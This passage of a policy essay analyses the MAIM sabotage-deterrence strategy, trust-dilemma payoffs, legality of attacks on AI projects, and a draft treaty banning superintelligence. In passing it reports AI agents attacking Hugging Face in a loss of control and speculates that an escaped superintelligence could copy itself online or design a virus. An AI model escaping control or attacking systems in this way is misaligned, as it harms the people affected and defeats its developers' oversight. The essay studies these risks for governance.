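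This answers the objection that MAIM creates the uncertainty. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects will find it harder to ignore a doubtful report, so MAIM could make false alarms more harmful even if it reduced their number.

Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and disrupt it without missiles. But the strategy also requires companies to protect their model weights from terrorists. A company could in principle keep out terrorists and other criminals while remaining open to the best state hackers. It would then have to trust every state that got in not to lose, sell or publish what it took.

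### Where is the line?

Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing". The United States could add a little computing power each month without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. By the time China was sure the total had become intolerable, it might be unable to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose one fairly specific line, which they call an intelligence recursion. A developer crosses it when a large number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. This would be sensible to watch for, since it is the most likely way for a small lead to become decisive. But a company could keep a few people to approve each experiment and claim that AI was only assisting them. Hendrycks has been less definite about other dangers. He answered "It would depend" when an interviewer for Lawfare, an American legal publication, suggested that a system superintelligent only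 in hacking or biology would be enough to trigger the strategy.

David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections expect it to take months to years. Delaney points out that the threat is useful only within a certain range of speeds, because rivals will miss progress that is too fast and have no reason to attack if it is slow enough for them to catch up.

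Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Courts also routinely apply vague words such as "reasonable". But the legal comparison weakens their argument, because a vague legal standard depends on a court that both sides must obey. Under MAIM, the government that feels threatened both interprets the standard and enforces it. Regular talks could narrow disagreements about what counts as dangerous, but they would not provide a neutral judge.

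### How much time would sabotage buy?

A cyberattack might ruin a few weeks' work, and a company can move its training to another site or rebuild. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney is more optimistic about sabotage, because computing power is still concentrated in a few places and protecting it would take a developer time and money. An attacker might also claim to have hidden a flaw in a model, which would make the model's owner hesitate to use it for military work.

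*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) identifies a deeper problem with the threat. If a state that races can lose only its project to sabotage, it may as well race, because it would also lose the project by giving it up.

Suppose that winning the race is worth V, the chance of successful sabotage is q, and sabotage brings an extra loss X on top of the lost project. Measured against giving up, racing pays when

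(1 − q) × V > q × X

If sabotage causes no extra loss (X = 0), racing is still worthwhile even when sabotage succeeds 90% of the time (q = 0.9). At that success rate, with V set at 100, X has to exceed about 11 to deter racing. A saboteur can raise X by threatening sanctions or wider attacks, but doing so also makes war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The threat would make the rival spend money on defences and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. If the rival still refused inspections and fortified its data centres, other states would have ample evidence of its hostile intent and could consider stronger action.

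The last step is dangerous because a government that fortifies a data centre may be planning to dominate the world, or may be responding to rivals that have announced they might attack data centres. Before the invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments also treated incomplete cooperation as a sign of guilt. Mazarr recommends hardening and dispersing AI facilities to keep the peace, so a government that followed his advice could look belligerent to one that followed MAIM.

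### Would the attacks stay limited?

Saboteurs can be deterred too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk losing power to American AI rather than attack and probably face a confrontation with a nuclear state. Data centres also serve ordinary businesses and perhaps the armed forces, so an attack intended to be narrow could look like the start of a war.

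Mazarr and his co-authors at RAND feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race itself. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the leading models. The best argument for responding in stages is that starting with minor sabotage gives both sides time to negotiate, though this assumes the target takes the first attack as a warning, not the start of a larger one.

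Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what one expects to happen without MAIM. Take an invented case in which researchers have a 50% chance of making superintelligence safe if the United States races alone, and a 70% chance if threats force both countries to slow down. Suppose also that nuclear war and loss of control are equally bad, and let w be the chance that the threats lead to nuclear war. MAIM is then better when

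(1 − w) × 0.7 > 0.5

which means that w must be below about 29%. An American official who values a future shared with China at only 80% of one led by the United States would accept a risk of no more than about 11%. A Chinese official would probably accept more than 29%. People in other countries would suffer from the war too, but neither government would have to ask them.

### Could the threat be lawful?

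Hendrycks and Khoja claim that other states could see a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and that critics who call the threat of sabotage coercive mistake self-defence for aggression. The UN Charter does not support this, because training a model is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one. Hendrycks and Khoja call the project itself an imminent threat, which would allow states to act once a rival becomes able to attack, rather than once it is about to. Israel made the same argument for bombing the Osirak reactor, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

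Their answer about speed makes the legal problem worse. If a recursion takes months or years, rivals have time to detect it and to deliberate, so sabotage would fail Webster's test. If it takes only days, the legal argument for sabotage is stronger, but rivals would have too little time to detect the recursion and stop it.

The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be, so a threat to attack a rival's project has to meet the same legal test as the attack. In the same opinion, the judges could not agree that nuclear weapons would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy it could cite that passage, but it would still need a right of self-defence, and a forecast about a computer program would be a weak basis for one.

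Milder sabotage is easier to justify legally. Spying isn't force, and many governments count a cyberattack as force only if its effects resemble those of a conventional attack. Ruining a training run probably wouldn't count as force, though it might still be unlawful interference in another state's affairs. International law lets a state break some of its lesser obligations in response to another state's unlawful act. But no treaty in force forbids building superintelligence, so the builder has done nothing that would justify such a response.

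A state could also plead necessity, which can excuse breaking a lesser obligation if that is the only way to escape a grave and imminent peril. Necessity fits the fear of losing control of AI better than self-defence does, because it doesn't require anyone to intend an attack. But it cannot excuse the use of force, and the American and Chinese vetoes make Security Council approval unlikely.

### The evidence of 2026 and the case for resilience

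Mazarr disputes the future that MAIM assumes. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. A model may design excellent software years before anyone can turn its scientific ideas into weapons. On this view, there would be no single moment when one country could disarm the rest, so governments would have less reason to attack. He adds that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to fear such a moment so far.

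He instead expected a series of separate dangers, the first perhaps only months away, from criminals using AI and from systems that caused harm on their own. He notes that some people already saw a warning in Moltbook, a website launched in January 2026 where AI agents post messages to one another. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July fits his forecast well, because it was a serious loss of control that didn't move the United States any closer to dominating China.

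Other evidence from 2026 favours Hendrycks. In September, Amodei warned that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, an early form of the recursion that MAIM is meant to prevent. This doesn't show that the last steps will be sudden, but we can no longer assume Mazarr's gradual path.

Mazarr proposes that the two powers formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr also wants the United States to keep up in AI, improve its intelligence gathering, and make its data centres and public services hard to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most mental work.) They want the United States to prepare for rapid changes in its rivals' AI-enabled forces, and they reject both an all-out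 race and limits on the pace of development.

Resilience has an advantage over every other restriction considered so far, because a government can protect its own power grid without judging another's intentions. But resilience offers less protection if one country gains an overwhelming lead, and it does not stop a careless developer from losing control of its system.

### Is the race a trust dilemma?

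Three months before MAIM appeared, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion from almost the same assumptions in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argued that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would invite attack. The race would also encourage developers to cut corners on a system powerful enough to defeat armies. Even the winner might lose its democracy, because the few people who controlled the system would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens. Governments that understood these risks should prefer that nobody race.

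They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are these:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **The United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by doing the same and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States does slightly better by racing too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so each has little reason to trust the other's promise to hold back.

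These numbers also show how much trust the two sides need. Let p be the probability Washington assigns to China holding back. Holding back is worth 10p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9 (about 11%). Even poor inspections could provide that much confidence, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification doesn't have to be close to perfect.

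However, the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident. If it were more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A president who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" probably puts that number high. RAND has not settled which game applies, and one of its studies is titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared risks to the game, such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation.

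Inspections can expose military secrets, the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Katzke and Futerman think this would matter less for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and governments could keep their military systems elsewhere. They admit that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Inspectors may also struggle to tell such a project from an ordinary commercial one, since companies train each new general-purpose model on the same kinds of chips as the last.

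Katzke and Futerman expect little need for enforcement, because the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". Their solution therefore relies on an implicit threat, while Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to replace much of the spying and sabotage. The two pairs still disagree about what would persuade governments to accept inspectors. Katzke and Futerman rely on a shared understanding of the danger, and Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will not hurry without pressure.

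The threat of sabotage may discourage racing if countries that hold back are spared. Suppose winning alone is worth 12 and mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, so each wants to race even if the other holds back. If a rival can sabotage the project half the time and leave the racer with nothing, racing alone is worth only 6 on average, and holding back is better. But if a country that kept its promise to hold back also had a 50% chance of being sabotaged and left with nothing, holding back would be worth only 5, and racing would again be better.

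## A ban led by the United States and China that binds outsiders

If the United States and China agreed not to build superintelligence, they would need limits that inspectors could check and a policy towards countries that had not joined. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team published a draft treaty that covers both, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its fifteen articles are meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to control it. The team admits that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

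### What the draft forbids

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that ability before training a model, so the limits apply to compute:

| Computing power | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using listed techniques only |
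| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would keep the list of techniques. It could also allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

The ban sets a low limit on training compute because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could go on using those models.

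Owners would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

#### A ten-day training run

Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a Portuguese-language model on 500 H100s for ten days (864,000 seconds). At half its top speed for 8-bit numbers, each chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second, so the run uses

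500 × 989 × 10^12 × 864,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP

How the draft treats this run depends on the details:

- If Brazil has joined and the university starts from scratch, it has to give the Technical Body its code and access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors then have to approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse.
- If the run lasts 24 days, it passes 10^24 FLOP and is illegal.
- If the university spends the same ten days improving a model that already exists, it breaks the 10^23 limit.
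- If Brazil has not joined, parties would normally refuse to sell it the chips. If the university found some anyway and went over the limits, the draft would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence.

Like Lilienthal's rule on uranium mines, this presumption means the judge doesn't have to guess at intentions. But a Brazilian university has obvious, harmless reasons to want a model that writes good Portuguese.

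### The limits on research

Limits on compute would not stay effective for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, four years from now 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today.

The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which of these projects may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

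Scher and colleagues think governments could police the ban because few people do the relevant work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

That might work against large companies, which need money, chips and staff. It would work much less well against a few people trying a different kind of AI on ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues concede. Ideas are also hard to contain once several people can work them out. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after others published similar information.

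Even good policing might not be enough for a ban that lasts decades. If policing cut the yearly gain from a factor of three to 1.3, a fixed limit would still allow about fourteen times as much after ten years. The Technical Body would have to keep lowering the limits, and each reduction would restrict more harmless work.

### How inspectors would check

The checks on chips would work roughly like this:

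1. Within 120 days, each party finds its large chip clusters, moves them into declared facilities where necessary, and gives the Technical Body a list. It updates the list at least every 90 days.
2. The Technical Body tracks new chips from the factory until someone installs them.
3. Inspectors, cameras and power meters at each facility check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors may also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match.
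4. If nobody can verify what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.
5. If a party suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection. Once the request is approved, the host has to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but may struggle to find one with fewer than 100. Finding chips that have already left the legal market would be harder. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in little more than a day, so inspectors would have to find the site before it started running.

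A more serious flaw is that the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection of its own territory, because these inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council and the two countries are its only members at first. Both would still have their spies and satellites, and the Technical Body would have to pass them everything it learned, while other countries would have to trust what the two chose to tell them.

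### What happens to countries that stay out

Under Article I, parties must assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states. The draft does not define "reasonable measures". Article I also restricts AI chips and the factories that make them to parties, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". It refers to Articles V and VII, which let states keep large clusters only if they declare them and accept monitoring.

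Under Article VI's export ban, parties would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need the Technical Body's permission to sell non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Read literally, that includes the processor in practically every new phone. Non-parties could still rent AI chips in member countries and use existing models online, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could cut off both if necessary.

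The full list of enforcement measures is long:

| Measure | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Refuse a training run | American or Chinese inspectors |
| Pause a run, or order the owner to switch off chips | The Technical Body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Punish researchers who do banned work | Each party, under its own law |
| Halt chip production that inspectors cannot monitor | The Technical Body, subject to the same veto |
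| Cap the world's yearly production of AI chips | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Deny chips and machines to non-parties | The Technical Body, subject to the same veto |
| Order a party in breach to accept more monitoring or give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend force | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Impose trade restrictions, sanctions, asset restrictions or visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council | Any party |
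| Sabotage computers, seize chips, disable facilities or launch military strikes | Any party with "credible evidence" |

The measures in the last row are called Protective Actions. They must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The attacker may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and must stop once the threat is gone. It must also publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

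These conditions cover much of what the UN's High-level Panel asked for in 2004, except for its demand that the Security Council decide. Under the draft, one government can judge the evidence and attack without publishing that evidence. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, and because it works by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. A non-party that suffered a mistaken attack could not file a complaint, and the draft provides no compensation. Buchanan and Keohane had at least proposed impartial reviewers and a deposit to pay for mistakes.

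### What the two leaders give up and what they keep

The nuclear-weapon states kept their bombs when they asked others to do without. The United States and China would have to stop training frontier models, and the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead. This is a real sacrifice, and it makes the draft much fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the activity that matters most. The exemption returns in who controls the agreement:

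| | United States and China | Other parties | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| May train above 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No |
| May own large chip clusters | Yes, with monitoring | Yes, with monitoring | No |
| Approve other countries' training runs | Yes | No | No |
| Vote on inspections and violations | Yes, each with a veto | No | No |
| Amend the agreement | Yes, if both agree | May only make suggestions | No |
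| Pay the regular budget | Yes | No | No |

The power to amend is the most troubling of these. An amendment takes effect for everyone as soon as the Executive Council agrees, so a country might join under one set of rules and later be bound by another. It could leave with twelve months' notice, but before leaving it would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. It would also remain open to attack if others suspected it of building superintelligence.

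The two leaders would also keep their best models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the proposed limit. American companies could keep selling access to such models, while a French or Indian company could not legally train a competitor at that scale. Over several decades, that would be a large commercial advantage. Anyone could still use powerful models whose weights are already public, which would reduce the advantage but not remove it.

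China might object too. It trails in chipmaking, and a ban on research into better AI chips would stop it from catching up. It could buy foreign chips fairly freely, but the United States could veto sales of chipmaking machines to it. In return, China could veto a Dutch sale of those machines to an American factory. Salib expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and China might think this deal would do that.

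Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that no ban can work without the United States and China, and that a body with few members can change the limits quickly when the technology changes. They expect other powerful states to join it later. An ordinary country that joined the ban would get easier access to chips, help with security, freedom to use AI under supervision, and some assurance that nobody else is building something that could kill its people.

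These are good reasons for letting two countries set a technical limit in an emergency, but not for letting the same two approve amendments alone, since amendments are seldom urgent. The draft already lets the head of the Technical Body change the limits at once for thirty days, so requiring a vote of all parties on permanent changes would cause little delay.

### Does one superintelligence endanger everyone?

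Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, so a ban has to cover every country. Their argument holds only if the builders of a superintelligence could not control it, it could harm people far away, and a country outside the agreement could build one.

Experts disagree most about control. A model's goals emerge from training, and nobody can reliably read or correct them in the weights. Developers also fail at easier tasks, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is an alarming number for any technology, but most respondents put the chance lower. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that developers can lose control of current systems, but it did not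 show that a more capable system would try to kill anyone.

If a superintelligence escaped control, distance would offer little protection. It could copy itself over the internet, and a virus it designed would spread across borders.

The claim about outsiders is true of only a few countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China alone stopped, the next developer might reach their level in a couple of years. That developer would need thousands of advanced chips and many skilled researchers, which perhaps a dozen countries could gather. The two leaders could address nearly all the present danger by persuading those countries to join, and could offer them seats on the Council instead of threatening them. More countries would need to be included if training became much cheaper.

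When the feared harm is human extinction, the expected-harm test would justify bombing almost any suspect data centre. Mistakes are therefore likely unless the attacker must first get someone else's agreement.

The premise that one superintelligence endangers everyone also strengthens the outsiders' claim to a say, because it gives Kenya as much reason as China to know what is happening in American data centres. Under the draft, Kenya could ask for an inspection, but the United States could refuse.

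### Can a treaty bind a country that never signed it?

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". This is also a general rule of international law, so it applies even to states that never joined the Convention.

The export ban is mostly consistent with the rule that a treaty binds only its parties, because it restricts the sellers. A non-party might complain to the World Trade Organization, but it has no general right to buy chips. Article I's promise not to build superintelligence does not bind a non-party such as Brazil, because Brazil never made that promise and the United States and China cannot make it on Brazil's behalf.

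The authority to use force against non-parties is even harder to defend. Two governments cannot give each other permission to attack a third. The UN Charter forbids the use of force, and under Article 103 Charter duties override those in any other treaty. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 and describes early action as "pre-emptive". But it allows an attack when a state is about to begin forbidden work. That could be years before anyone builds a superintelligence, so under international law the attack would be preventive rather than pre-emptive.

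The draft is easier to justify for countries that join, because they accept the possibility of intervention in advance. Buchanan and Keohane later explored a similar form of consent. Even a country that joins could reasonably ask who checks the evidence.

The UN Security Council can lawfully bind all UN members by imposing duties on them under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. In 2004, through Resolution 1540, it required every member to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, whatever treaties that member had joined. The United States and China hold two of the five vetoes, so they would need to persuade Russia, France and Britain and find enough other votes. Those three would probably want seats on the Executive Council, which would also make it less dominated by the United States and China. In the draft, however, an appeal to the Security Council is only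 one of several steps a party should normally try before it attacks, and the party could still attack if the Security Council refused.

### Other designs for a ban

The best-known call for a prohibition is a statement, much shorter than the draft treaty, that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. It called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Requiring public support gives ordinary people a say, which the draft treaty does not. But the statement does not specify how to measure either condition, and it does not cover enforcement.

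Anthony Aguirre, who heads that institute, proposed in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* to cap training at 10^27 FLOP and set a numerical limit on how fast a system may run. His training cap is a thousand times higher than the draft treaty's, so it would restrict far fewer companies and countries. It would also leave a much smaller safety margin if models became dangerous sooner than expected.

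Scher and colleagues discuss several variations on their design. In one, governments would destroy existing AI chips and stop making new ones, so a country that broke the ban might need ten years to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI. In another, the treaty would not mention military action and would leave governments to infer the threat, as arms control agreements usually do. Scher and colleagues prefer to state the threat openly, because that would deter violations better and because the treaty could then limit it.

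Some of their ideas would restrain the United States and China more effectively than the Council could. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently disable the chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. The two countries could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if either withdrew. This resembles Lilienthal's plan to spread atomic plants around the world, and it would give smaller states something to bargain with. Scher and colleagues left these measures out in favour of "minimal deterrence methods", so nobody could do much if the United States or China broke the agreement.

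### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the two governments have mainly agreed to talk. In September 2026 Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical, but the American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". The dialogue therefore concerns AI in general, and neither text mentions a ban.

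Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue came "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November and that senior officials were still contacting each other directly.

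Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The account did not mention chips, as CNA points out, although Washington had tightened its controls on them that week. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. This rule would be useful, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement.

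Trump spoke both for and against AI regulation. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At the summit in Shenzhen he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Both objections would clearly apply to a treaty that stopped every American company from training a frontier model.

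Scher and colleagues expected a slow start. They sketched a path that begins with joint declarations, then moves to secure communication channels and information exchanges, then to limits and trial inspections, and finally to the treaty. The promised incident channel belongs to the second stage. This is some progress, but governments can set up a hotline without giving up anything, and the difficult bargaining starts with the limits.

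Support for a ban has grown somewhat in the United States. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who helped write the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the danger of losing control to superintelligence. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, responded with a post calling on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Her party had just won both houses of Congress, but her post does not commit it to a ban.

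The dialogue does not restrict other countries, but they have no part in it. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked hospitals in Kenya, the United States would have promised to alert China but not Kenya. China would find it hard to defend a stronger version of this arrangement, because its foreign ministry condemned exclusive groupings in AI three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where India, Brazil and the European Union could ask to join the incident channel.
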